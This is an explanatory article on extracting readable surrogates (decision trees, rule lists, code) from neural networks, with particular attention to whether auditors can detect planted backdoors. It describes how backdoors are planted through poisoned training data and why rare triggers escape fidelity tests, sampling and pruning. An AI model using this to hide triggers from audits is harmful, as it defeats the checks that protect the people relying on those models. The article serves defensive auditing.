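# Extracting rules and programs from trained neural networks, and whether hidden triggers survive the extraction

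## What is a surrogate, and why would an auditor want one?

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes a list of numbers describing a case, such as an image or a loan application, passes them through layers of simple units and returns an answer. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products to a constant and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them step by step on examples with known answers until the network makes few errors on those examples. Networks that recognise images have millions of weights.

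A network's weights describe its function completely, but they are much harder to read than an ordinary program's source code, which has named quantities and explicit conditions. Anyone who has the weights can compute the network's answer to any input, but will struggle to tell which inputs matter or whether some odd combination of them would produce an odd answer. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), in a survey of ways to combine networks with decision trees, call this lack of transparency the primary obstacle to using networks in fields such as medical diagnosis.

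A surrogate is a simpler, readable model built to imitate a trained network. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reserves the term "global surrogate" for a readable model that approximates the original over all possible inputs, rather than only near a single case. Global surrogates are the kind that matter to an auditor. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and traced the first rule-extraction method to 1988. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described the task in terms that still apply, as producing a description "that is comprehensible, yet classifies instances in the same way as the network".

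### Trees, rule lists and programs

Take a toy lender that approves people who have a steady income and have never missed a payment. A decision tree asks a sequence of questions about the input and gives its answer at the leaf it reaches:

```
steady income?  no  -> refuse
                yes -> missed a payment?  yes -> refuse


no  -> approve
```

A rule list is an ordered list of if-then rules, of which the first that matches decides:

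```
if no steady income, refuse
else if missed a payment, refuse
else approve
```

And a program can be any piece of code that computes the answer:

```
def decide(steady_income, missed_payment):
    blocked = missed_payment or not steady_income
    return "refuse" if blocked else "approve"
```

All three compute the same function here, and a reader can check each of them by eye. Harder rules can be much longer in one form than in another. A program can count, so it can express "refuse if at least five of these nine warning signs are present" in one line, while a tree that asks about one sign at a time needs 252 leaves. With trees and rule lists, though, every decision comes with a short reason, which is the path or rule that produced it.

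Surrogates in any of these forms become unreadable if they grow large enough. In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) describe a trade-off between how closely a surrogate follows its original and how easy it is to read, because a closer match often requires a more complex surrogate.

### From outside or from inside

Black-box extraction, which older papers call pedagogical, builds a surrogate using only the network's answers to chosen inputs. In an example from the documentation of *ReasonX* (2026), an explanation tool, five lines of Python train a network on a table of data, collect the network's answer for every row, and fit a decision tree at most three questions deep to those answers. Fitting the tree uses neither the correct labels nor the network's weights.

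White-box extraction uses the network's weights or its internal activations, the values its units take on a given input. The older term is "decompositional" because, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues explain, these methods typically derive rules for each hidden and output unit separately, then chain them into rules that lead from inputs to answers. Some methods mix the two approaches.

Black-box extraction works on any kind of model, even when a vendor offers only an interface that returns predictions. White-box extraction only works on a particular kind of network, but it might let an auditor find the mechanism behind a hidden behaviour in the weights before any query has triggered it.

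It is less clear how much that prospect matters in practice. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had the language model GPT-6 Astra audit models that predict how patients fare after a stroke, and asked it to write a surrogate for each. They audited two neural networks twice, once with queries alone and once with the weights available as well. The surrogates reached an R² of 0.947 with queries alone and 0.951 with the weights (R² measures agreement between numerical outputs, and 1 is perfect). Two networks are a small sample, and both were clean, so the comparison doesn't show whether the weights would help someone looking for a rare fault.

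### Fidelity and accuracy

Write N(x) for the network's answer to an input x, S(x) for the surrogate's answer and h(x) for the correct one. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, sets out two measures that are easy to run together:

fidelity = 1 − Pr[S(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Pr[S(x) ≠ h(x)]

Both probabilities are measured over a set of test inputs, so fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is right.

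Fidelity and accuracy can differ widely. On a set of heart-disease records, the trees that Craven and Shavlik extracted had a fidelity of 94.1% and an accuracy of 81.8%. On a set of DNA sequences, the trees had a fidelity of 85.7% and an accuracy of 87.6%, so they were right more often than they agreed with the networks they came from.

Zhou shows that a surrogate can't always have both accuracy and fidelity. When the network gets an input wrong, a surrogate that copies the mistake loses accuracy, and one that gives the correct answer loses fidelity. Which loss to accept depends on what the surrogate is for. Accuracy should come first for someone who used the network only as a tool for making a good, readable predictor. Someone who wants to understand the network should choose fidelity, and should even be wary of a surrogate that outperforms the network, since it has evidently left out some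 of what the network does. An auditor belongs in this second group, because the purpose of the audit is to find the network's mistakes.

One limit of fidelity is that its formula compares only answers, so a surrogate may always agree with the network and still reach its answers in a different way. Bonasera and Carrizosa call agreement in answers external fidelity and agreement in the underlying reasoning internal fidelity, and note that internal fidelity is particularly hard to assess.

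The other limit is that a surrogate's fidelity depends on the test inputs. Its fidelity gap is the difference between its fidelity on ordinary inputs and its fidelity on some particular set, such as rare or unfamiliar ones. A surrogate is free of gaps by definition only if it gives the original's answer on every possible input. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), which deals with attackers who copy other people's models, calls such a copy functionally equivalent and points out that it has a fidelity of 1 on every distribution of inputs. The paper also observes that matching a model on the inputs people usually care about is significantly easier, because those inputs tend to occupy a thin slice of all the possible ones. That helps an attacker, but an auditor has reason to worry about the inputs outside that slice.

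### Triggers and backdoors

A trigger is an input pattern that makes a network depart from its usual behaviour. A backdoor is a trigger and the behaviour it sets off, both put there on purpose.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration of a hidden trigger in *BadNets*. They trained a network to recognise US street signs but to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it carried a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. On signs without a sticker, the network's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They sketch the mechanism as two networks side by side, where one performs the intended task, the other detects the trigger, and a final layer lets the second overrule the first. In practice, the customer usually specifies the network's layout and would notice an extra part, so the attacker has to train the detector into the network's ordinary weights.

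Attackers usually plant a hidden trigger by slipping doctored examples into the training data. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) explains that some attackers add the trigger to an example and change its label to the answer they want, while others leave the labels correct so that anyone inspecting the data sees nothing mislabelled.

Customers typically test a network they buy by measuring its accuracy on data they have held back, but this test can miss a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a network to approve or refuse loans, then checks the network on a random sample of typical applicants. This check will not reveal what the network does on inputs that are rare among such applicants. A dishonest firm could build in a backdoor and sell borrowers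 instructions for changing a few insignificant digits of the requested amount so that the network approves the loan.

### To summarise or to certify

At this point, the bank might reasonably ask for a surrogate, a translation of the network that a person can read from beginning to end, instead of testing the network case by case. Whether that helps depends on which of two things the bank wants from the surrogate.

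An auditor may want a summary of which facts about an applicant usually count, in which direction, and roughly how they combine. A surrogate with 97% fidelity can provide this well. The missing 3% is a known imprecision, which is acceptable in a summary.

An auditor may instead want a certificate that the network does what the surrogate describes and nothing else. Average agreement between the two cannot support such a certificate, because it must hold for every input, including those that hardly ever occur. The literature often blurs this use with summarizing the network's usual behavior. For instance, *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) states that extracted rules can validate that a network works as expected "in terms of overall logic flow". A summary of the overall logic flow can miss a backdoor, because a backdoor is an exception to that flow.

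Engineers have tried to use extracted rules for something close to certification. Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004), in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, studied a network that kept learning during flight, in an experimental control system that NASA had tested on a modified F-15. They argued that testing on data similar to the training data was not enough to certify software in such a role. So they extracted rules from networks trained on simulator data. Each rule paired a range of speeds, altitudes and angles with a range of outputs, and they compared those ranges with the project's written requirements. A rule that extended beyond the permitted flight conditions would point to a fault, such as a badly chosen starting value.

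That check is sensible and can catch real mistakes. But the method set each rule's bounds to the smallest and largest training values that one unit of the network had handled, so the rules don't cover conditions missing from the training data. Darrah and colleagues also measured only 82% agreement between rules and network on a standard set of flower measurements, and had no comparable figure yet for the flight data. The rules gave the engineers a summary of the network but fell well short of what certifying it would require.

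### A loan network with one exception

An invented example makes the difference exact. A bank buys a loan-screening network that takes 40 yes/no inputs and outputs either "approve" or "refuse". All 2^40 possible applications (about 1.1 trillion) are equally likely. The network's ordinary rule is a balanced decision tree, T, with 8 leaves. It checks 3 inputs on each path and uses at most 7 in total. The seller has also planted a backdoor that reverses T's answer when 16 other inputs match one exact pattern. The remaining inputs have no effect.

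Now suppose that an auditor extracts a surrogate and obtains T, without the trigger. Sixteen yes/no inputs can take 2^16 = 65,536 patterns, and one of those sets off the reversal. The surrogate and the network therefore disagree on a share 2^−16 of all applications, and

fidelity = 1 − 2^−16 ≈ 99.9985%.

The surrogate's fidelity is 100% on applications without the trigger and zero on applications with it. This is the largest possible fidelity gap, yet it barely affects overall fidelity. Accuracy is even more misleading. If T is the rule the bank wanted, the surrogate is 100% accurate and the network slightly less so, so anyone who ranks surrogates by accuracy will prefer the one that has lost the backdoor.

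The rarity of the pattern does not protect the bank either. An innocent applicant has a 2^−16 chance of matching it by accident, but a borrower who has paid for the secret can deliberately submit any of the 2^24 (nearly 17 million) applications that contain it.

Auditors have successfully found more common faults. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 clinical models, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed or a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated. Their auditor, using only queries, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. However, it knew which kinds of problem to look for, and even the rarest flaw changed the prediction for about 1% of patients. The trigger in the loan network is about 650 times rarer.

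If the seller had been honest, the network would have been T, and a perfect extraction would have returned the same 8-leaf tree. On a test set of a thousand random applications, the tree would very likely score 100% fidelity against both the honest network and the backdoored one. What can an auditor then infer from a surrogate that looks clean?

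## How are decision trees and rule lists extracted from a network?

Most extraction methods query the network on a sample of inputs and fit a tree or a set of rules to its outputs, so this surrogate can only reflect behaviour that appeared in the sample. Researchers then usually compute the fidelity score on a separate set of inputs, so both sets matter to an auditor.

### TREPAN

Most later tree extractors descend from TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in the mid-1990s. It starts from ordinary tree learning, in which an algorithm looks for the question that best separates the training examples by class, divides the examples by their answers, and repeats the search on each part. Each division leaves fewer examples for choosing the next question. A thousand examples spread evenly over a tree with 8 leaves, for instance, leave only 125 at each. A trained network removes this shortage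 because it can label any number of made-up inputs.

TREPAN first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's answers. It then grows the tree one node at a time, always expanding the node n with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The product measures how much disagreement is left at the node, so TREPAN works on the most common disagreements first.

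Before splitting a node, TREPAN generates more examples if too few training examples reach it (the minimum was at least 1,000 in all the published runs). If the path to a node is "steady income, no missed payment", TREPAN keeps those two values fixed, draws every other input at random in proportion to how often its values occur in the training data, and queries the network for a label. Because it draws each input separately, the made-up applicants can combine values that no real applicant would have, such as an age of 19 and thirty years of employment.

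To choose the split, the algorithm finds the best question about a single input, then tries to improve it by turning it into an m-of-n question, which is true when at least m of n listed conditions hold. It adds one condition at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one, for as long as the score improves. The earlier rule "at least five of these nine warning signs" is a single question in a TREPAN tree. To reach it from one sign, the search has to add eight conditions, and each addition has to improve the score.

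TREPAN turns a node into a leaf when nearly all the inputs that reach it very probably get the same answer from the network. It keeps querying the network until there is less than a δ probability that the majority answer's share is below 1 − ε. Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05, so a leaf marked "refuse" may cover a region where the network approves as many as 5% of applicants. TREPAN also stops growing the tree once it has 15 internal nodes (the nodes that hold questions).

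Craven and Shavlik tested networks with at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. They measured fidelity on held-out examples from the same data sets as the training examples. TREPAN also reached 95.9% fidelity on US congressional voting records and 92.4% on a task of finding protein-coding stretches of DNA. On the protein-coding task, its trees averaged 10 internal nodes, compared with 155 for C4.5, a standard tree learner trained directly on the data, which was slightly less accurate. These were good results for the time, but they don't show how well the trees matched the networks on unusual combinations of values, because the scores didn't include the made-up inputs.

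### Sampling along a path

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) also generate fresh inputs for each node, but from a more realistic distribution than TREPAN's. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training data, which describes the data as a set of bell-shaped clusters, each with its own centre and spread in every input. One cluster can hold young applicants with short careers and another older applicants with long ones, so the mixture can preserve links between inputs that TREPAN loses.

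Every question in their trees has the form "is input i at most t?". The path to a node therefore confines the inputs to a box, with a lower and an upper bound on each. To draw an input from inside the box, the algorithm does the following:

1. It works out how much of each cluster's probability lies inside the box and multiplies this by the cluster's overall weight.
2. It picks a cluster at random in proportion to these products.
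3. It draws each input from that cluster's bell curve, cut off at the sides of the box.

Every sampled input falls inside the box. An older method, Breiman and Shang's "born-again trees", samples from the whole distribution and discards the inputs that fall outside the box, which leaves hardly any new inputs at the deeper nodes.

The algorithm labels the new inputs with the model's answers and looks for the question that best sorts them. It scores a region C by its weighted Gini impurity,

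H(C) = (1 − Σ_y Pr[f(x) = y | C]²) × Pr[C],

where f is the model. The part in brackets is the chance that two random inputs from the region get different answers, and Pr[C] is the share of all inputs that fall in the region. The gain from a question is the node's H minus the H of its two children. At each step the algorithm splits the leaf with the largest gain.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree that the same procedure would build with unlimited samples. With enough samples, sampling noise therefore has little effect on the tree, but the proof does not show how closely even the unlimited-sample tree would match the model.

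They compared their method on twelve models with CART, a standard algorithm that fits a tree without generating extra inputs. On held-out test records labelled with the model's answers, their trees matched the model better than CART's in all twelve cases, though most of the gains were small. The F1 score rose from 0.949 to 0.956 for a neural network that classifies breast tumours, and from 0.820 to 0.842 for one trained on 97 prostate-cancer records. F1 combines the share of the tree's positive answers that match the model's with the share of the model's positive answers that the tree finds, so these scores aren't directly comparable with TREPAN's percentages. On a small control task where they reported plain agreement, it rose from 78.6% to 81.3%.

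The extra samples also made the trees more repeatable. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly extracted trees from one model of diabetes risk, using 2,000 samples per node, two trees shared 52% of their questions on average, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the averages rose to 67% and 25%. So an auditor who runs the better method twice on the same model should still expect about a third of the questions to change.

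None of these fidelity scores comes with a guarantee. In 2025, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, adapted a classical result from learning theory to provide one. In its simplest case, the auditor draws m inputs at random from some distribution and finds a tree that agrees with the model on all of them. If

m ≥ (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ),

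where |H| is the number of trees under consideration, then with probability at least 1 − δ the tree's fidelity on that distribution is at least 1 − ε.

Ozaki and colleagues tried this on four language models of the BERT family, which filled in "he" or "she" in sentences that gave a person's period of birth, region and occupation. To guarantee 80% fidelity with 90% confidence, their formula requires 132 sentences for a tree with 3 internal nodes and 329 for one with 18. But the template allows only 360 different sentences, so an auditor could have tried them all. Halving the allowed error ε doubles the required sample, and the guarantee covers only the distribution the sample came from. They measured their reported errors on the sampled training sentences.

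A natural extension would be to combine this guarantee with TREPAN's method of generating inputs node by node. Ozaki and colleagues leave that for future work because drawing inputs to fit a particular path changes the distribution, so the theorem would need reworking.

### From trees to rules

Joining the answers along each path of a decision tree with "and" gives a set of rules, one per leaf. These rules never conflict or leave a gap, because every input reaches exactly one leaf. Rules from other sources can do both. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) calls a set of rules contradictory if no network could obey all of them, and defective if they allow more than one output for some input. A rule list avoids conflicts through its fixed order and gaps through its final "else".

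Extractors can also build a rule list directly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that existing solvers search for the best tree or rule list under a size limit, and that they work just as well when a network's answers replace the correct labels. These solvers don't have to choose questions one at a time, but they still maximise agreement on a sample. The survey distinguishes this from exact conversion, where the surrogate must equal the original on every input.

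Bastani and colleagues found that their trees were much more faithful than rule lists on a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They suspect this was because the rule-list software required them to convert 4 continuous inputs into 28 yes/no inputs, which made overfitting more likely.

*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) introduced RuleFit, which attaches weights to its rules. It was designed to predict data, so it normally learns from correct labels. To extract rules from a network, one trains RuleFit on the network's answers instead. RuleSHAP, a later extractor, fits rules of this kind to a model's outputs.

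The algorithm first grows a series of small trees, each on a random part of the data. Each new tree is fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, which is called boosting. The algorithm then turns every node below the root of each tree into a candidate rule, which combines the conditions on the path to that node. A tree with t leaves supplies 2(t − 1) rules, so 300 trees with four leaves each supply 1,800 in total. In one of the paper's examples, a rule picks out unmarried renters aged 18 to 33, and matching it raises the predicted odds that someone goes to bars and nightclubs.

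Then comes the selection. Let r_k(x) be 1 if the input x matches rule k and 0 if it doesn't. RuleFit makes its prediction with a weighted sum,

F(x) = a₀ + Σ_k a_k r_k(x),

and chooses the weights a_k that minimise

Σ_i L(y_i, F(x_i)) + λ Σ_k |a_k|.

The first term adds up the prediction errors over the training examples. The second, called the lasso penalty, grows with the total absolute size of the weights. It pushes many weights to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding rules. A larger λ leaves fewer rules. The penalty also has a stronger effect on rules that very few training examples match.

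The remaining rules need more careful reading than a rule list does. All the rules that match an applicant count and their weights add up, so a reader can't tell the decision from any one of them. Friedman and Popescu also didn't report a fidelity score for RuleFit, because they had no network to imitate. They judged the method by how well it predicted data, including 100 simulated data sets with 10,000 records each. Someone who uses RuleFit as an extractor has to choose the inputs for a fidelity test.

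### Rules decoded from hidden activations

Older white-box methods build chains of rules that quickly become unmanageable as layers are added, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most rule-extraction methods suit only shallow networks. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) avoids these chains by extracting rules from a single layer that the auditor chooses.

For each unit in that layer and each class, their method looks for the activation threshold t that best separates the class from everything else. It scores a threshold by its purity:

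purity(t) = (share of the class's inputs with activation ≥ t) + (share of all other inputs with activation < t).

A useless unit scores about 1 and a perfect one scores 2. The method keeps the best few units for each class and treats "this unit is above its threshold" as a yes/no condition. Each training input produces a pattern of conditions that hold or fail. Every distinct pattern among a class's inputs becomes one clause, and the rule for the class holds if at least one of its clauses does. A decision-tree learner then condenses these long rules into shorter ones.

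The rules still refer to hidden units, which a loan officer can't interpret. For data in tables, Geng and colleagues fit another small tree that predicts from the original inputs whether each condition holds. For text, they blank out a word and check whether the condition changes. This translation adds a second approximation to the one the rules already make.

The method's fidelity ranged from 90.3% to 92.7% on four small data sets. Each figure is an average over five random splits into training and test sets, so here too the test inputs resemble the training inputs.

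Ordinary tree fitting can fail on one of these data sets, XOR. Its inputs are ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct class depends on whether exactly one of the first two is above one half. Geng and colleagues fitted C5.0, a conventional tree learner, to the network from outside, and it produced a single clause with a fidelity of 53%, close to chance. C5.0 looks for the single question that gives the most information about the class, but on XOR no question about one input gives any. Even with unlimited samples, every possible first question has a gain of zero. TREPAN and the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues choose their first question in the same way. A trigger that depends on sixteen inputs at once poses much the same problem.

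Geng and colleagues also applied their method to DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters, which another developer had trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules decoded from the last layer classified 80.58% of test tweets correctly, and the model itself 80.59%. These accuracies don't measure fidelity, which is how often the rules and the model give the same answer. If the two made their mistakes on different tweets, they would disagree on 39% of the test tweets, and the fidelity would be only 61%.

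*xDNN(ASP)* (2026) takes the same shortcut, inferring high fidelity from the similar accuracies of the extracted rules (94%) and the network (96.3%). The inference is safer here because the rules are wrong on only 6% of the test inputs and the network on 3.7%, so the two must agree on at least 90.3%.

The DistilBERT rules also lose a lot when they are translated into words. For the sadness class, the translated rules amount to keywords such as "sad", "lost" and "depression", some of them tied to a position in the sentence. They reached an F1 score of 0.499, better than a standard emotion dictionary (0.297), but they leave much of what the model does with sad tweets unexplained. An auditor would read these translated rules, but the 80.58% figure applies to the rules about hidden units.

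### Size against fidelity

For a given extraction method, a larger surrogate can match the network more closely. In Ozaki and colleagues' work on four language models, disagreement between the trees and the models on the sampled sentences fell steadily as the trees grew from 3 to 18 internal nodes. The trees matched all four models on every sampled sentence only when they reached 18 nodes.

Across methods, the relation is much looser. Geng and colleagues compared four extractors on MAGIC, a data set of 19,020 simulated telescope recordings in which the task is to tell gamma rays from background particles:

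| Method | Average number of clauses | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| C5.0 | 57.8 | 85.4% |
| ECLAIRE | 392.2 | 87.4% |
| CGXPLAIN | 7.4 | 91.5% |
| NeuroLogic | 6.0 | 90.8% |

ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN are earlier white-box methods. ECLAIRE's rule set is more than fifty times the size of CGXPLAIN's but less faithful to the network, so an auditor can't assume that a long rule set captures the network's behavior thoroughly.

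In the loan network from the previous section, the last 0.0015 percentage points of fidelity require far more leaves than all the rest. The 8-leaf tree T already has a fidelity of 99.9985%. To include the backdoor, a tree that tests one input at a time needs a chain of 16 more tests below each of those leaves, for a total of 136 leaves. Anyone who stops adding leaves when the fidelity curve flattens out will stop at 8 and leave out the backdoor.

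TREPAN's m-of-n questions allow a much smaller tree to represent the backdoor. A tree with one 16-of-16 question at the top, T on one side, and T with its answers reversed on the other has 15 internal nodes, which is the limit Craven and Shavlik set in their experiments. A readable surrogate can therefore represent the trigger, but finding the trigger is difficult.

Some recent work improves both size and fidelity by simplifying the data before fitting the tree. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) study a simple type of network that classifies items in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. For each paper, they compute a minimal set of words, in the paper and its neighbours, that is enough to fix the network's answer whichever of the other words are removed. They then fit decision trees to these sets.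 Across their benchmark data sets, this gave up to 30.2% higher fidelity and up to 83.8% fewer rules than an earlier method, LogicXGNN. However, the rules' conditions refer to the words in these sets, and computing a set requires the network's answer for that paper. The rules' input therefore already contains some of the answer, which inflates the fidelity score.

More data of the same kind improves the trees only up to a point. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes decision trees fitted to single units of a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. The researchers trained the trees on 60 to 30,000 games and tested them on 500 others. Performance had almost levelled off by 6,000 games.

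For larger language models, researchers have begun to extract rules for small parts of the network. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied "features" in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. These are patterns of internal activity isolated by a helper network, and the researchers tried to predict from the preceding text when each would be active. A typical rule is that a feature becomes active when "If" appears and "then" follows later. About 100 such rules described most features well, although features in the higher layers needed more rules and still fitted less closely. The researchers also found cases where one extra word suppresses a feature that the rest of the text would have activated, which people are likely to miss if they study only the examples with the strongest activity.

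To score the rules, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 passages on which a feature was most active and 100 random passages on which it was inactive, and kept half of them for testing. This test is easy because it leaves out the weak and doubtful cases and makes a rare feature look common. If rules caught 90% of the active passages and wrongly flagged 5% of the inactive ones, the feature would be active in 95% of the flagged passages on an evenly split test set. In ordinary text where only 1% of passages activate the feature, it would be active in only 15% of those flagged.

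## How is a network turned into code?

Trees and rule lists suit inputs with a fixed set of fields, such as a loan application. Many networks instead read sequences of varying length, and even a simple task on sequences, such as finding the most frequent letter in a string, would need an enormous tree. A program can do this task with a short loop and store intermediate results in named variables, so a reader can check each step.

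Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the conversion of small recurrent networks into code. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their method, MIPS, searches for the smallest network that makes no test errors on a task, simplifies its weights, and records the hidden states that occur on the training examples. If these states form clusters that represent bits or whole numbers, lookup tables can describe the network, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables. It wrote correct Python programs for 32 of 62 tasks. One program adds binary numbers by carrying digits, and Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that it is correct for any two binary numbers. The proof does not cover the network itself, which they tested only on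 sampled inputs.

Three methods from 2026 produce code from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or digits, and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Its attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones or, in some models, in both directions. Small networks called MLPs then transform the numbers at each position separately.

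### Decompiling a transformer

RASP is a family of small programming languages designed to describe what transformers compute. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, define a version called D-RASP and a method for translating trained transformers into it. A D-RASP program starts with two variables, which hold the token at each position and the position's number. It builds everything else with four operations:

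- `select` scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one.
- `aggregate` averages a variable over the positions so far, with more weight on those that have higher scores.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately.
- `project` converts a variable into a score for each possible output token.

Together, `select` and `aggregate` do the work of an attention head, while `element_wise_op` does the work of an MLP. For a current position i and an earlier position s, `select` computes

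α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s),

where q and k are variables and A is a table of numbers. If both variables hold the token and A is the identity matrix, the score is 1 when the two tokens match and 0 when they differ. To average a variable w, `aggregate` turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

v(i) = Σ_{s≤i} w(s) e^{α(i,s)} / Σ_{r≤i} e^{α(i,r)}.

With no scores, this is a plain average, so applying it to the token variable gives each symbol's share of the string so far.

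One of the extracted programs uses exactly that. It comes from a network trained on strings of opening and closing brackets, nested at most four deep, whose task is to output which symbols may come next:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

Line 1 computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that starts every string. The start marker occurs only once, so its share equals that of a single bracket. Line 2 compares the shares and allows another opening bracket while fewer than four are open, a closing bracket while at least one is open, and the end of the string when the brackets balance. The last two lines turn the result into a yes or no for each symbol.

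The comparison itself doesn't appear in the code, however. Line 2 calls a function that the network learned, and a reader has to work out what it does from sample inputs and outputs, of which Huang and colleagues show 11.

To extract such a program, the method first rewrites the whole network, treating every route that information can take through the layers as a separate variable. The resulting program gives exactly the same outputs as the network if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers at each position. But this program can be far too long to read. On the task of finding the most frequent letter, it had 56 lines for a network with one layer and 16,201,616 lines for a network with four.

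The method then cuts connections, putting a constant in place of the information that each one carried. In outline, it minimises

(average difference between the pruned and original outputs) + λ × (number of connections kept),

where the average runs over randomly generated inputs and a larger λ gives a shorter program. Both networks for the most frequent letter shrank to equivalent programs of three lines. Finally, the method tries to replace the remaining learned tables and functions with standard ones from a library, such as "the two tokens are equal". This often fails. In the published programs, library functions replaced only 19% of the MLP operations.

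Huang and colleagues tested faithfulness by running the pruned version and the original on random inputs of up to 150 tokens. An input counts as a match only if both give the same prediction at every position the network was trained to predict. The share of inputs that match, which they call "match accuracy", is a strict form of fidelity. They counted a decompilation as successful if its match accuracy was at least 90%, and their successful programs averaged 95%.

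By this standard, the method worked for 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting numbers or copying a string, and for 9 of 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule such as "no three zeros in a row". These results come from the best network the researchers could train for each task. They also trained ten networks for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, varying only the random seed, and 56 of those 80 networks yielded a short program.

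In the main results, every successful extraction came from a network that still worked on inputs up to three times as long as those it was trained on. Huang and colleagues suggest that the others rely on tangled shortcuts that no short program describes. They also doubt that a whole language model could have a short RASP program, although parts of one might.

An auditor would at least notice when the method fails to find a short program. A backdoored network that otherwise follows a simple rule is more dangerous, because it could yield a short program that passes the 90% test and omits the backdoor. The exact program from the first stage would contain the backdoor, but nobody can read 16 million lines. Pruning makes the program readable but can remove the backdoor. Removing a connection that matters on only one input in 65,536, like the trigger in the invented loan network, adds almost nothing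 to the average difference, yet keeping it is penalized as much as keeping any other connection. The pruning algorithm may not even encounter the trigger, because its first stage uses at most 50,000 different inputs, and a trigger that rare has about a 47% chance of not appearing among them.

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how much a program depends on the inputs used to extract it. Six networks were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did badly on much longer ones. When the researchers pruned and scored these networks on short inputs only, three became decompilable. The resulting programs would not match the networks on longer inputs, so they could not explain why the networks fail there.

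### A transformer built for extraction

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the network to make code easier to extract. In an ordinary transformer, the same numbers can carry several pieces of information at once, which makes them hard to interpret. The paper proposes a "Discrete Transformer" that keeps these pieces of information separate. Each module adds its result to a list as a new number instead of mixing it into the existing ones. An attention head can only copy one number from one position. Each MLP computes a single new number, usually from at most two inputs. The network's output is a weighted sum of all the numbers on the list.

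During training, each module starts with a soft mixture of the numbers it could read. The training procedure gradually lowers a setting called the temperature, which forces the mixture towards a single choice. By the end, the network is close to a wiring diagram, and the researchers extract the code in three steps:

1. For each attention head, they test two hypotheses on a validation set: that it copies from a fixed distance back, or that it picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window.
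2. For each MLP, they record inputs and outputs on the validation set and use symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to find one that fits.
3. They start from the output and work backwards, replacing each variable with its formula and dropping variables whose output weights are very small.

One network learned to report whether the last two bits of a sequence differ. Apart from the lines that fetch the bits, the extracted program amounts to

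V3 = 3.57 (V1 − 0.41)(V0 − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56 V3 + 0.17 V0 + 0.10 V2 + 0.07 V1,

where V0 is the current bit and both V1 and V2 hold the previous one. Multiplied out and rounded, this is V0 + V1 − 2·V0·V1, which equals 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. It is the same XOR pattern that defeated a conventional tree learner in the tests by Geng and colleagues. Here one MLP reads both bits together, so the regression can find the interaction directly.

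The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer reached 100% accuracy on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. MIPS had solved 21 of the same 24. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't represent. Its worst result was 2% accuracy on a task about motion in a magnetic field.

These accuracies measure the programs against the correct answers, so they would not reveal a missing backdoor. Any of the extraction steps could lose one. A head passes the fixed-distance test if it copies from that distance at a large fraction of positions, so a head that copies the previous token except after a certain pattern could enter the program as one that always copies the previous token. The formulas for the MLPs only have to fit values that occur in the validation data. The last step prunes variables based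 only on their output weights, so it could remove one that is normally zero but becomes huge when a trigger appears. Zhang and colleagues tested this pruning on three tasks and found no loss of fidelity, but none of the three networks had a backdoor.

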